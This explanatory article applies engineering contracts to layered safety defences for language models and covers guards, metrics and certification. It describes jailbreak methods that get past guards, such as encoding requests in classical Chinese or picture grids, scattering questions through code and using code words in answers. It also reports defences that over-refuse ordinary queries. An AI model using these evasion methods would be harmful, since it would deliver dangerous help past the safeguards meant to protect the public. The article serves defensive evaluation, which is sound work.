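# When safety components for language models compose and when their guarantees fail to combine

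## Layered defences and contracts

Deployed language models usually run with additional safety software. The most common kind is a guard, a separate classifier that reads a request or a response and either blocks it or lets it pass. WildGuard and Llama Guard are two well-known examples. Adding a guard doesn't require changing the model, so a company can use one with a model that somebody else trained. If the guard blocks a request, the user gets a fixed refusal message instead of an answer.

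Guards classify requests by their wording, but a person can disguise a harmful request by writing it as a set theory problem, as code to complete, in classical Chinese, or as text inside a picture. A guard that would block the plain English version may let the disguised one through, while the language model behind the guard still decodes it. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the decode gap. Engineers respond by adding more components, and then have to work out whether the combined system is safe.

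### One request, four components

Zhang and colleagues built a defence of this kind for vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. It consists of a target model, which is the language model that answers the user, and three components that protect it: a decoder, a guard and a reguard. Suppose a user sends a picture of a short passage in classical Chinese, with the typed message "Please answer the question in the picture." In plain English, the passage is a question about how to forge a doctor's prescription.

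The decoder runs first and does two jobs. It copies out all the text in the picture and adds one sentence about anything there that is not text. The pipeline joins this transcription to the typed message; call the result r. In the example, r is a polite English sentence followed by a line of Chinese characters. The decoder then restates r in one or two sentences of plain language, which gives d: "How do I forge a doctor's prescription?" The instruction for this step forbids solving the request or complying with it, because a decoder that started answering would be one more way to get harmful text out of the system. When a request has no picture, r is just the typed text. (Engineers also use "decoder" for the part of a language model that produces the next word. That is a different thing.)

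The guard then classifies d. If it flags d as harmful, the user gets the fixed refusal and the process stops.

If the guard passes d, the reguard step runs the same guard on r, the text before decoding. Although the decoder was meant to make this unnecessary, the second run is useful because restating a request can lose information. A request inside a coding exercise may be restated as a bland sentence about finishing a program, when some guards would have flagged the code itself. A request scattered over the cells of a grid may be lost in a two-sentence restatement, though the full transcription still contains the pieces. The pipeline therefore blocks the request if either run flags it. Both runs receive only text that the decoder took from the picture, so both miss whatever it failed to transcribe.

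A request that passes both runs goes to the target model in its original form, including the picture and Chinese characters. The target never receives d, and it may still refuse the request.

The guard, the reguard and the target therefore each work on a different version, or *view*, of the request. When the guard passes d, it has checked only d, so how much we can infer about the original picture depends on how faithful the decoder was.

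The target's own refusals differ from the defences in front of it because they come from training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It studies safety mechanisms that work outside the weights and leaves out fine-tuning methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because a company using somebody else's model often has no access to the weights. A company can test a guard separately, replace it or turn it off, but it cannot turn off the target's refusals and has to measure them as they are. The distinction is slightly less clear in the design of Zhang and colleagues, where the decoder is the target model itself under a different instruction, so retraining the target also changes the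 decoder.

### Where contracts come from

Car and aircraft makers faced a version of this assembly problem decades earlier. They used to do most of their design in house, but in the 1980s strong independent suppliers emerged, and manufacturers began to buy entire subsystems and fit them together. According to *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007), this contributed to errors that were found late, during integration, and caused delays and considerable extra cost. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reproduces industry figures for the automotive sector in 2008, in which 63% of integration, test and verification tasks ran late, against about 30% of architecture and specification tasks.

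Often the cause was something nobody had written down. The engineers who design a brake controller may assume that sensor readings arrive within a few milliseconds, and the firm that makes the sensor may never hear of it. The 2018 book lists typical omissions from the specifications that manufacturers gave suppliers: how often and in what way other parts fail, which other subsystems compete for the same resources, and the limits of the conditions of use.

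Some of the theory for dealing with this came out of SPEEDS, a four-year European research project that ended in April 2010. *Better design with more savings*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research-results service, puts the funding at more than €9 million. Airbus Deutschland coordinated the work, and the partners included Daimler-Chrysler, Bosch, Saab and INRIA, the French computer science institute. According to CORDIS, the project set out, among other aims, to establish formal "contracts" between design groups, within and across companies, and set a target of cutting development costs by 60%. In their own evaluation, the industrial partners credited contracts with substantially better requirements, but this is fairly weak evidence because they had helped to develop the method.

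The 2007 report gave the project its mathematics, but it credits the idea to Bertrand Meyer, who attached preconditions and postconditions to pieces of a program in the language Eiffel. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) traces the idea further back, to Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare's work on proving programs correct. Hoare's rule has the form "if A holds before this program runs, then B holds after it." The embedded-systems version replaces "before" and "after" with conditions on everything that happens while the component operates, because components such as brake controllers run continuously. By 2018 there were many rival versions, and *Contracts for System Design* put them under one general theory. It describes contracts as a technical counterpart of the legal agreements between firms that build a system together.

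Researchers have since extended the method to language models. Bensalem and colleagues propose a chain of contracts for agents, which are language models that act through software tools or machines. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that compiles contracts about an agent's tool calls into small automata that check the calls as the agent makes them.

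### What it means to satisfy a contract

A component's contract is a pair (A, G), where the assumption A describes the environment the component needs and the guarantee G describes what it delivers in that environment.

Take a refrigerator. Its manual might state that in any kitchen between 10 and 32 °C, it keeps food at 5 °C or below. To make this exact, Benveniste and colleagues, in the 2007 report, work with *runs*. A run is one complete history of everything relevant, which for the refrigerator means the temperature of the kitchen and the temperature inside. A is then the set of all runs in which the kitchen stays between 10 and 32 °C, and G is the set of all runs in which the inside stays at 5 °C or below. The refrigerator is a set of runs too, namely all the runs that can happen with this particular machine. Call that set M. The refrigerator satisfies its contract when

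M ∩ A ⊆ G

In every possible run of this machine where the kitchen stays in range, the food stays cold. Four runs are enough to show how this works.

| Run | Kitchen | Inside | In A? | In G? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 °C | 4 °C | yes | yes |
| 2 | 30 °C | 5 °C | yes | yes |
| 3 | 25 °C | 9 °C | yes | no |
| 4 | 40 °C | 15 °C | no | no |

If only runs 1, 2 and 4 can happen with a machine, then M ∩ A contains runs 1 and 2. Both are in G, so the machine satisfies the contract. If run 3 can also happen, the machine does not satisfy it. An equivalent condition is M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of runs outside A. This form makes it easier to see that the supplier's machine may do anything when the kitchen is out of range but must otherwise stay within G.

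In run 4 the food spoils, but the refrigerator still satisfies its contract. Suppose the owner moves it to a garage that stays at 40 °C all summer. Every run that can happen there lies outside A. Counting only those runs, M ∩ A is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, including G. The refrigerator could run warm, freeze the milk or sit unplugged in the garage without violating the contract. This is vacuous satisfaction, a term that *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) applies to specifications whose assumptions are false. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) formalises the theory in Coq, a program that checks proofs. Under its definition too, a state that the assumption excludes satisfies the contract, and the contract guarantees nothing about that state.

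An unplugged refrigerator satisfies the contract only while it stays in the garage, because it would fail in a 20 °C kitchen. A contract whose assumption no surroundings can meet is worse, because every component satisfies it everywhere, whether it works or not.

The definition is right to limit a supplier's responsibility to places where the assumption A holds, since the supplier cannot answer for every garage. To conclude that a component will work where somebody has installed it, we need to know both that it satisfies its contract and that its surroundings satisfy A. *OCRA*, a paper by Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta on a tool for checking contracts, treats these as separate conditions. If the environment does not meet the assumption, the component is not compatible with that architecture, however well it was built. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) still uses the same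 two tests, one for the component and one for its environment. Showing that the environment, or the guarantees of the other components, make an assumption true is called *discharging* the assumption.

A guard can have the same kind of contract as the refrigerator. Suppose its developer tested it on plain English and guarantees that it flags harmful requests if the text is in plain English. Somebody installs it without a decoder and sends it the classical Chinese passage. The guard lets the passage through, and the target explains how to forge a prescription. The guard has still satisfied its contract because the contract's assumption was false, so an auditor who checked the guard against its contract would find nothing wrong with it.

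A guard's assumption is harder to uphold than a refrigerator's, because attackers deliberately look for inputs that fall outside it, whereas nobody heats a kitchen to 40 °C to make a refrigerator fail.

The definition is also too strict for a guard. A single harmful request in plain English that slips through breaks the contract, because that run is in A but outside G. No real classifier catches every such request, so Bensalem and colleagues attach a probability to the guarantee: a layer delivers G with probability p when its assumption holds. This requires rates that can be measured.

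### Attack success and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer past the defence. Suppose a tester translates 50 harmful requests into classical Chinese and sends them through all four components. The guard blocks 30 and the reguard blocks 8 more. The target refuses 7 of the remaining 12 and answers 5, but one answer is too vague to help anybody. Four requests succeeded, so the attack success rate is 4/50, or 8%. Zhang and colleagues have a separate language model judge each response, and their rule does not count vague answers or responses that only repeat or discuss the request. The guard missed 20 of the 50 requests, or 40%, but a request it misses becomes a successful attack only if every later component fails too.

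Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that go unanswered, whichever component refused them. Suppose the tester now sends 200 harmless requests. The guard blocks 12, the reguard blocks another 10, and the target refuses 8 of the rest, so over-refusal is 30 out of 200, or 15%. Zhang and colleagues count the total this way because a user with an innocent question "meets whatever refuses them". They also report how much of the total the defence added. If the target alone would have refused 10 of the 200, the extra layers added 20 refusals, or 10 percentage points. The guard and reguard blocked 22 requests, but the target would have refused two of those anyway.

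Each rate means little without the other, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. Both rates depend on which requests the tester picks. Zhang and colleagues take their harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard public collection. Their harmless requests come from the hard portion of OR-Bench, which is designed to provoke needless refusals, so a company would probably see less over-refusal in ordinary traffic.

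People who build a layered defence usually start with facts about its parts, such as the share of harmful requests that a guard blocked in its developer's tests, or how often the target refuses when it runs alone. Each fact comes from a particular set-up. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that checking a software component before deployment does not, in general, rule out errors in use, because nobody can verify its assumptions without knowing the environment. In a layered defence, much of each component's environment consists of the other components. The guard receives whatever the decoder wrote, and the target receives only what the guard and reguard let through. Can facts about the parts show that the whole is safe, and if so, which facts are needed?

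## Stating what the whole system must guarantee

A team needs to write down what "safe" means for the whole system before it can answer that question. If it starts from the parts, it tends to adopt their definitions of safety. For example, if its guard flags harmful requests in plain English, the team ends up limiting the whole defence to plain English without noticing that this leaves out the classical Chinese passage.

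The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to state their requirements before planning their safeguards. A company can start from its usage policy. For example, if the policy bans using the model for cyber attacks, the safeguards must prevent that use. AISI also recommends naming the threat actors and any other assumptions. The result is close to a contract (A, G) for the whole system, with the attackers in A and the limit on harm in G. G must also include the service that harmless users get.

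### Which outputs count as harm

Zhang and colleagues count each harmful answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built guards that screen requests to Anthropic's Claude models, and the models' answers, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and they argue that a non-expert gains much only if the model answers the vast majority of the questions those steps raise, reliably and in detail. They therefore test instead for *universal jailbreaks*, which are single prompting strategies that get such answers across a whole domain.

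The same system can meet one definition and fail the other. The 8% attack success rate in the earlier example falls far short of a universal jailbreak, so a contract that forbids only universal jailbreaks would allow it. That seems reasonable for nerve agents, where one answer is a small part of the work, but wrong for a threatening letter, where one answer is enough to do all the harm.

The contract must also specify how much detail makes an answer harmful. Sharma and colleagues ran a bug-bounty programme in which participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They scored each answer against key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards, and counted it as harmful if it scored at least half of that model's average. By this rule, nine of the 113 reports contained harmful answers to more than six questions. When they required about as much detail as the unguarded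 model gave, no report contained harmful answers to more than five.

Some participants found it easier to exploit the scoring than to get past the guards. They elicited very long answers that earned points through volume, or reworded a question until it looked harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that their own evaluation protocol appeared to be the weakest component.

Encoded attacks cause a different scoring problem, because the target often repeats the encoded request. Under the standard rules, a grader can mistake a repeated harmful request for a harmful answer, and a repeated harmless question for a helpful answer. This would make attack success look too high and over-refusal too low, so Zhang and colleagues don't count either kind of repetition as an answer. The contract should specify details like this, because two teams that grade repetition differently will get different numbers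 from the same system.

### Which attackers the contract covers

The assumption A includes the attackers. Each kind of attacker the team adds makes A larger, which makes M ∩ A ⊆ G harder to satisfy.

A fixed set of attacks is the easiest to test, and anyone can repeat the test later. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until something works. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read), claims robustness only against fixed attacks. The paper also reports trying an adaptive method, a program that improves its injections by trial and error. Against most of the defended models, the program's reward stayed at zero, so it had no signal to learn from. *RAISED* does not claim that these models resist adaptive attacks, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

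A guarantee about a fixed set of attacks can be true and useful, but it is very weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero, and its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of gap for agents, where the defences that did best on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

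A contract that covers every adaptive attacker is probably out of reach. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The practical option is to write limits on the attacker into the contract. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a good example. Its attacker can alter a pop-up and restyle its own web pages, but cannot touch the defence, the user's task, or the agent's prompt and weights. The attacker may query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and read what comes back.

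Other teams limit the attacker's hours or money. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested Anthropic's earlier guards against eight target questions. Participants in a bounty programme found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight with half the detail an unguarded model gives, after 27 hours of work on average. Against a newer guard that reads each answer together with its request, they found one, after 100 hours. A two-stage version that uses less compute was about as robust, with participants finding serious weaknesses at almost the same rate per query. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no single jailbreak from the programme worked on every question. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The system could therefore satisfy a contract that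 covers only bounty participants but not one that covers such experts.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

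None of these figures shows how many hours or dollars are enough. To find out, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a developer estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards, then feed that estimate into a model of how far the effort would deter real attackers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the aim as setting thresholds for a given level of risk.

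### Many weak attacks can add up to a strong one

Even with a fixed set of attacks, the contract has to say how to combine their results. Let B be the set of harmful requests and S the set of attacks. Write s(a, b) = 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request b past the defence, and 0 if it does not. Most evaluations report the per-attack mean, the average of s(a, b) over all attacks and requests. Zhang and colleagues argue for the *best-of-suite rate*:

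best-of-suite rate = (1/|B|) · Σ_b max_a s(a, b)

Each request's score is the maximum over the attacks, which is 1 if any of them worked and 0 otherwise. The overall score is the average over the requests. Here is a made-up example with four attacks and ten requests.

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
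| Classical Chinese | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Code completion | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Picture grid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

Each of the four attacks works on two of the ten requests, so the per-attack mean is 20%. But someone with all four attacks can get harmful answers to seven of the requests, which makes the best-of-suite rate 70%. That rate would have been 20% if all four attacks had worked on the same two requests, and 80% if they had never overlapped. We can't work out the best-of-suite rate from the separate rates alone.

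Zhang and colleagues found a gap of this size in practice. They ran eleven encoding attacks on 100 harmful requests, against two target models and five guards. With the best single guard on each target, at least one attack succeeded on 66% of the requests for Qwen2.5-VL and 82% for InternVL3, while the average success rate of a single attack was only 17 to 20%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the most successful attack against that guard broke 36% of the requests, and the other attacks broke another 30% that it missed.

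The two measures can even move in opposite directions. SemanticSmooth is a defence that paraphrases each request several times, runs all the versions and returns a response consistent with the majority. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of paraphrases from 5 to 10, eight of the eleven attacks became weaker and the per-attack mean fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the best-of-suite rate rose from 81% to 83%. The attacks had 16 fewer successes in total, mostly on requests that some other attack still broke. The extra paraphrases protected four requests from every attack but exposed six new ones. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.75), so the extra paraphrasing probably didn't make the system less safe, but it didn't help either. The mean alone would have suggested a modest improvement.

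The best-of-suite rate applies to an attacker who can try every attack on each request and recognise when one has worked, while the mean applies to one who tries a single attack, chosen at random. Most chat services allow more than one try, so the best-of-suite rate is usually the better choice for a contract. A provider that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests might reasonably claim a rate between the two, but the contract must then include the suspension rule.

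Adding an attack to the set cannot lower the best-of-suite rate, because a maximum over more terms is never smaller. A measured rate is therefore a lower bound on the rate for an attacker who has those attacks and others.

### What harmless users are owed

If G is only the set of all runs without a harmful answer, it is too weak, because a system that refuses every request has all its runs in G and so satisfies the contract whatever A is. This differs from vacuous satisfaction because it can happen even when the assumption is true.

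Anthropic has partly built such a system. Attackers in the bug-bounty programme spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on its prototype guards without finding a universal jailbreak, but the guards also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate Sharma and colleagues called impractical. For their next version, which covered only chemical weapons, they first set limits on false alarms, including at most 0.5 percentage points more than an unguarded system on a collection of real multi-turn conversations. They then searched for the guard settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The resulting system's refusal rate on production traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it cost 23.7% more to run. A later system by Cunningham and colleagues has a refusal rate of 0.05%.

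A defence can fail harmless users in ways other than refusing their requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind the eleven encoding attacks, tested 11 defences on six small open models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. They measured how often each defended model accepted unsafe questions and refused safe ones, how well it scored on standard tests of mathematics, health, law and instruction-following, and how much time, text and energy it used. The table shows their results for four of the defences on one model, Mistral-7B.

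| Defence | Unsafe questions accepted | Ordinary queries fully refused | Maths accuracy | Health accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 55% | 42% | 1× |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 42% | 1.1× |
| Llama Guard | 25.5% | 2% | 55% | 14% | 1× |
| Self-Defend | 1% | 67.7% | 1% | 10% | 1.1× |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 41% | 6.1× |

Self-Defend, which has the model reflect on a request before answering, looks excellent in the first column, but it is also close to the system that refuses everything. It fully refused 81% of a set of safe questions that contain alarming words.

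Adding Llama Guard caused no more refusals of ordinary queries than the undefended model and added almost no delay, but accuracy on health questions fell by two thirds. Llama Guard only inspects answers in this study, so it presumably blocked many correct ones. A contract that limits over-refusal as measured on general chat would miss this. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem, where false alarms rose more on chemistry questions than in ordinary traffic.

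SmoothLLM runs several altered copies of each request, and took about six times as long on all six models. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It preserved accuracy but fully refused 43 to 45% of ordinary queries, depending on the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues still recommend the filter as a default for general-purpose assistants because of its accuracy and low overhead, but their own refusal figures make that recommendation hard to accept.

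The first column is weaker evidence than the others. The unsafe questions contained no jailbreaks, so they don't test SmoothLLM against the attacks it was designed for. The side effects also depend heavily on the model. Self-Defend fully refused 67.7% of ordinary queries on Mistral but only 4.4% on Llama 3.1, so a team can't assume that a service figure measured on another model will hold for its own.

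### A filled-in contract

The contract below is for a hypothetical general-purpose assistant that accepts text and pictures, with a decoder, guard and reguard in front of the target. All the limits are invented. A real team would set limits based on its own risk estimates and what its users will tolerate.

| Part | Clause |
|---|---|
| Assumption: access | Attackers have ordinary accounts and see only final responses. They may know the design, but cannot read or change any model's weights, instructions or settings. |
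| Assumption: fixed attacks | Attackers may try each of eleven listed encoding attacks once on every harmful request. |
| Assumption: adaptive attacks | A skilled attacker may spend up to 40 hours revising attacks against the running system. |
| Assumption: harmless use | Harmless requests resemble a recent sample of the service's own traffic. |
| Guarantee: definition of harm | A response is harmful if it has at least half the useful detail of an unguarded model's answer. Repeating the request does not count. |
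| Guarantee: fixed attacks | The best-of-suite rate is at most 10% on 200 listed harmful requests. |
| Guarantee: adaptive attacks | No single strategy found within 40 hours gets harmful answers to more than half of 20 listed requests. |
| Guarantee: refusals | Over-refusal is at most 2% overall and at most 5% within medicine, law or chemistry. |
| Guarantee: quality | Accuracy on agreed maths, health and law tests is within 2 percentage points of the target model alone. |
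| Guarantee: speed and cost | Median response time is at most 1.5 times, and running cost at most 1.3 times, that of the target model alone. |

The system has to meet all the guarantees at once, so G is the intersection of the separate clauses. A system that refuses everything satisfies both attack clauses but fails the clauses on refusals and quality. If the service sends doubtful requests to human reviewers, the contract also has to specify how those requests count.

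It may be that no available system can satisfy a contract like this. None of the 30 configurations that Zhang and colleagues measured got the best-of-suite rate down to 40% while keeping over-refusal under 70%, though the harmless requests they tested were much more provocative than ordinary traffic. A team that can't meet its contract can raise the limit on over-refusal, cover fewer attackers or hold back the product, and having the contract in writing means it has to do so openly.

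## Contracts for the guard and the target model

The system contract limits harmful answers and refusals, but it doesn't specify what each component must do. Suppose a defence exceeds its limit on harmful answers when tested on fixed attacks. The guard may have missed requests it should have caught, or it may have received a view of them in which the harm was no longer visible. In the second case, a better guard would fail too. Separate contracts for the guard and the target help a team tell these cases apart.

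### The guard's contract

A guard's miss rate is the share of harmful requests it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. The contract below has three assumptions and two guarantees, and its limits are invented.

| Clause | How to check it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: the view carries the request's meaning | Ask reviewers to label the view alone, and compare their labels with those of reviewers who see the full request | Reviewers who see only the view pass the same harmful requests as the guard |
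| Assumption: inputs resemble those used for calibration | Test on whole sources of data that the developer never used | Error rates rise on a new source |
| Assumption: the verdict concerns the content the target will act on | Log what each component received, and compare | The target's answer draws on material the guard never received |
| Guarantee: the guard misses at most 5% of harmful requests | Count misses on a fresh labelled sample and compute an upper confidence bound | Reviewers find too many harmful requests in passed traffic |
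| Guarantee: the guard flags at most 1% of harmless requests | Do the same with harmless requests | Reviewers find too many harmless requests in blocked traffic |

### Too little context and too much

The first assumption can fail even when the guard receives clear English. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) presents 24 scenarios in which an AI agent proposes an action that is normally cautious but has become harmful. In one, a background process is writing heavily to a company's file server, and the agent proposes to log this and wait for a human reviewer. That would be sensible during a routine backup. But a monitor shows that the process has overwritten more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds and is adding ".locked" to their names, so waiting means losing the data.

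Three guards read only the proposed action: a keyword filter, Llama Guard 4, and a language model with a fixed written policy. They caught none of the 24 harmful actions. A fourth guard, which also received the state of the system, caught all 24 and blocked none of the 24 correct actions. On six openly destructive commands, the keyword filter and the language model caught all six, and Llama Guard caught three. The first three guards missed the 24 harmful actions because their input did not include the fact that made waiting dangerous, and extra training could not have supplied it. Choi and Kwon describe the fourth guard's score as an upper bound because they gave it exactly the information that decided each case.

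Giving a guard more context can break the second assumption. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each. On average, adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts when the guards screened questions and 8.4% when they screened answers.

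On the harmful questions, 72% of the changed verdicts went from correct to wrong, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about nine in ten of those changes were from correct to wrong. A single passage was enough to cause much of this effect, and randomly chosen passages also caused it.

The result was the opposite for harmless questions. About 14% of verdicts changed, and two thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. She et al. suggest that encyclopaedic text pushes guards towards a verdict of "safe", which helps both harmless users and attackers. A team that tested only for false alarms would conclude that the passages had improved the guard.

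The two general remedies tested helped little. Having one guard reason for longer reduced the changes by only about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Instructions to ignore the retrieved passages reduced the changes for several guards, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on harmful questions were in the wrong direction.

If the guard reads only the user's question, its input looks familiar, but the third assumption fails because the target acts on the question plus the documents. An instruction hidden in a retrieved document would never reach the guard. If the guard reads everything, the third assumption holds but the second may not. The safest course is probably to let the guard read everything and to measure its error rates on prompts in exactly that form, since a miss rate measured on bare questions doesn't transfer.

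### Bounding the guard's error rates

Developers often test a guard on a random portion of the same data they trained it on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this can overstate the guard's performance. Fomin used 18 public datasets to train classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt is rated higher than a random harmless one. On one model, the AUC was 0.996 with ordinary testing, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

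This is probably because datasets are easy to recognise. Some contain only attacks and others only harmless text, such as office emails, so a classifier can score well by learning which dataset a prompt resembles. Another classifier that Fomin trained identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Holding out whole datasets is therefore a much better check of the second assumption than a random split, although it doesn't test prompts that attackers design to look unfamiliar.

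If the assumption does hold, the miss rate is a matter of ordinary statistics. Suppose the guard misses k of m fresh harmful requests. The observed rate is k/m, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound u is the rate at which so few misses would occur with only a small probability β:

P(Binomial(m, u) ≤ k) = β

If the guard misses 5 out of 200 requests and β is 5%, the observed miss rate is 2.5% but the upper bound is 5.2%, so the result narrowly fails to establish the contract's 5% limit. Four misses out of 200 would have established it.

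Choosing the best of several guards loosens the bound, because the best result may be partly due to chance. A simple correction is to divide β by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, the bound for 5 misses in 200 rises to 7.4%.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to turn a general-purpose language model into a guard by varying only its written instructions. One version of the procedure writes 20 sets of instructions, computes a corrected bound for each, and keeps the set that passes the most harmless requests among those whose bound is within the limit. A second version uses test results to rewrite the instructions, but receives those results only in a restricted form so that the bound remains valid. On two prompt-injection datasets, with limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, every certified guard stayed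 within its limit on fresh data. The first version failed to certify any guard in four of its twelve settings, while the second always certified one.

However, with GPT-4o mini as the guard on the harder of the two datasets, lowering the limit on misses from 30% to 10% reduced the share of harmless requests that passed from 86% to 58%. The certificate does not cap the false-alarm rate, so the last clause of the contract needs its own bound. It also needs harmless test requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a guard that reads only requests, lists legitimate uses alongside the behaviour to block, including journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. Testers can use such a list to choose which harmless requests to sample.

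The bound assumes that future requests are independent draws from the same distribution as the test sample. Jawad and colleagues say that a change in the attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate it, and that it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. They did test an attacker who could try up to 100 variations of each attack. One prompt from an ordinary optimiser missed 80% of the attacks, while their guard with the 10% limit missed at most 7%. This test result is encouraging, but it isn't part of the certificate.

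### What a formal proof about a guard covers

A measured miss rate always leaves open the possibility of an attack that nobody tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to close that gap with a mathematical proof. Their guards work in two stages. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, turns a prompt into a vector x of d numbers. A final layer then computes a score between 0 and 1:

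f(x) = σ(w·x + b)

Here w and b are fixed weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The guard flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

Kezins and colleagues collect the vectors of known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate. They rotate the axes first so that the box fits more tightly. Since σ always rises, the lowest score in the box is at the point where w·x + b is smallest, and each coordinate can be minimised separately:

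z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) > τ, the guard flags every point in the box. For example, suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0 and τ = 0.5, with the first coordinate between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1. The lowest-scoring point is (1, 1), where z = 1 and the score is 0.73, so the guard flags the whole box. If the first coordinate could be as low as 0, the lowest score would be 0.27 and the proof would fail.

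The theorem is exact, but it assumes that the prompt's vector lies inside the box. It concerns only the final layer, so it does not guarantee that the transformer will put a new harmful prompt inside the box, and the team would still have to measure how often that happens. For the guard built on Llama 3.1 8B, only 23% of held-out harmful prompts fell inside the single box, so even a successful proof would have covered only those.

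Kezins and colleagues trained three guards themselves, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, and built the boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. None of the proofs succeeded, because every configuration contained points that the guard would pass. The researchers call these points safety holes, but a point in the box need not correspond to any text, and their method can't turn one back into words. The guards did give some of the original toxic texts scores as low as 0.002, so some holes correspond to real texts. But this also makes the failed proofs less informative, because a proof is bound to fail for a box around a text that the guard already misses, and ordinary testing would have found those texts.

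They also fitted Gaussian distributions, which are bell-shaped clouds, to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of each distribution the guard would flag. At the usual thresholds, this was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures describe the fitted distributions and should not go into a contract as detection rates. In a separate test, the Llama guard caught all 100 harmful texts, not 80% of them. BERT reached 100% at a lower threshold, but at that threshold it also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts.

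### Guards that read the answer too

An input guard has to classify a request before the target model answers it. Sharma and colleagues added a second guard that checked the target's answer without the request. Cunningham and colleagues tested this pair and found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation. One scatters the pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and asks the target to assemble them, so the input guard receives a program that looks harmless. The other asks the target to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, which makes the output look like a harmless recipe.

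An exchange guard checks the request first, then checks the answer together with the request, in small batches as the target generates it. This makes the third assumption much easier to satisfy, because the answer shows how the target interpreted the request.

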